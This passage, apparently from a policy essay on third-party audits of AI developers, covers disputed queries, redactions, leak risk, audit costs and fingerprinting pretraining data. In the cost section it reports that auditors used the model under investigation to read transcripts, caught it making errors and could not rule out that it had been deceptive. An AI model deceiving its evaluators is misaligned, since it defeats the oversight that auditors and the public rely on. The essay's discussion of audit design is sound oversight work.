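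When access is voluntary, developers can also refuse an investigation, narrow its questions or black out its findings. If a developer can reject any query in a private dataset check, it can block one that would expose a false claim. It needs some right to object, because a badly chosen query could reveal its data mixture, but someone else should decide whether the objection is valid. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes of this kind. The auditor could also publish the number of refused queries and the general subject of each.

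Redactions need a similar check. METR states in its report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text mentions it. That assurance is helpful, but METR is a party to the agreement. Brundage and colleagues propose sometimes giving regulators the full report. A regulator could then tell the public whether the redactions had changed what readers would conclude.

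Casper and colleagues argue that employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. Developers may object that every auditor is another person who could leak, but an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement and a waiting period is probably less likely to take a method to a rival than an engineer who leaves for a better offer.

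Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers than for small ones. The $400,000 of computing that METR used is about 0.3% of the cost of the $140 million training run, but would be 4% of the roughly $10 million that IBM spent on its flagship model. Skilled people may be harder to find than money. METR had so little time and so much text that it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model under investigation, to read the transcripts. METR caught it making errors and couldn't rule out that it had been deceptive. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* argues that outside safety researchers should have access to the same models as a developer's own staff. Access to models from several companies would also help, because an auditor could compare the models' readings of the same evidence.

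With very little effort, a developer can take a fingerprint of its pretraining data before a run and leave it with a third party, even if no auditor is ready to use it. If a dispute arises two years later, an auditor can at least check whether the developer has altered the dataset since.
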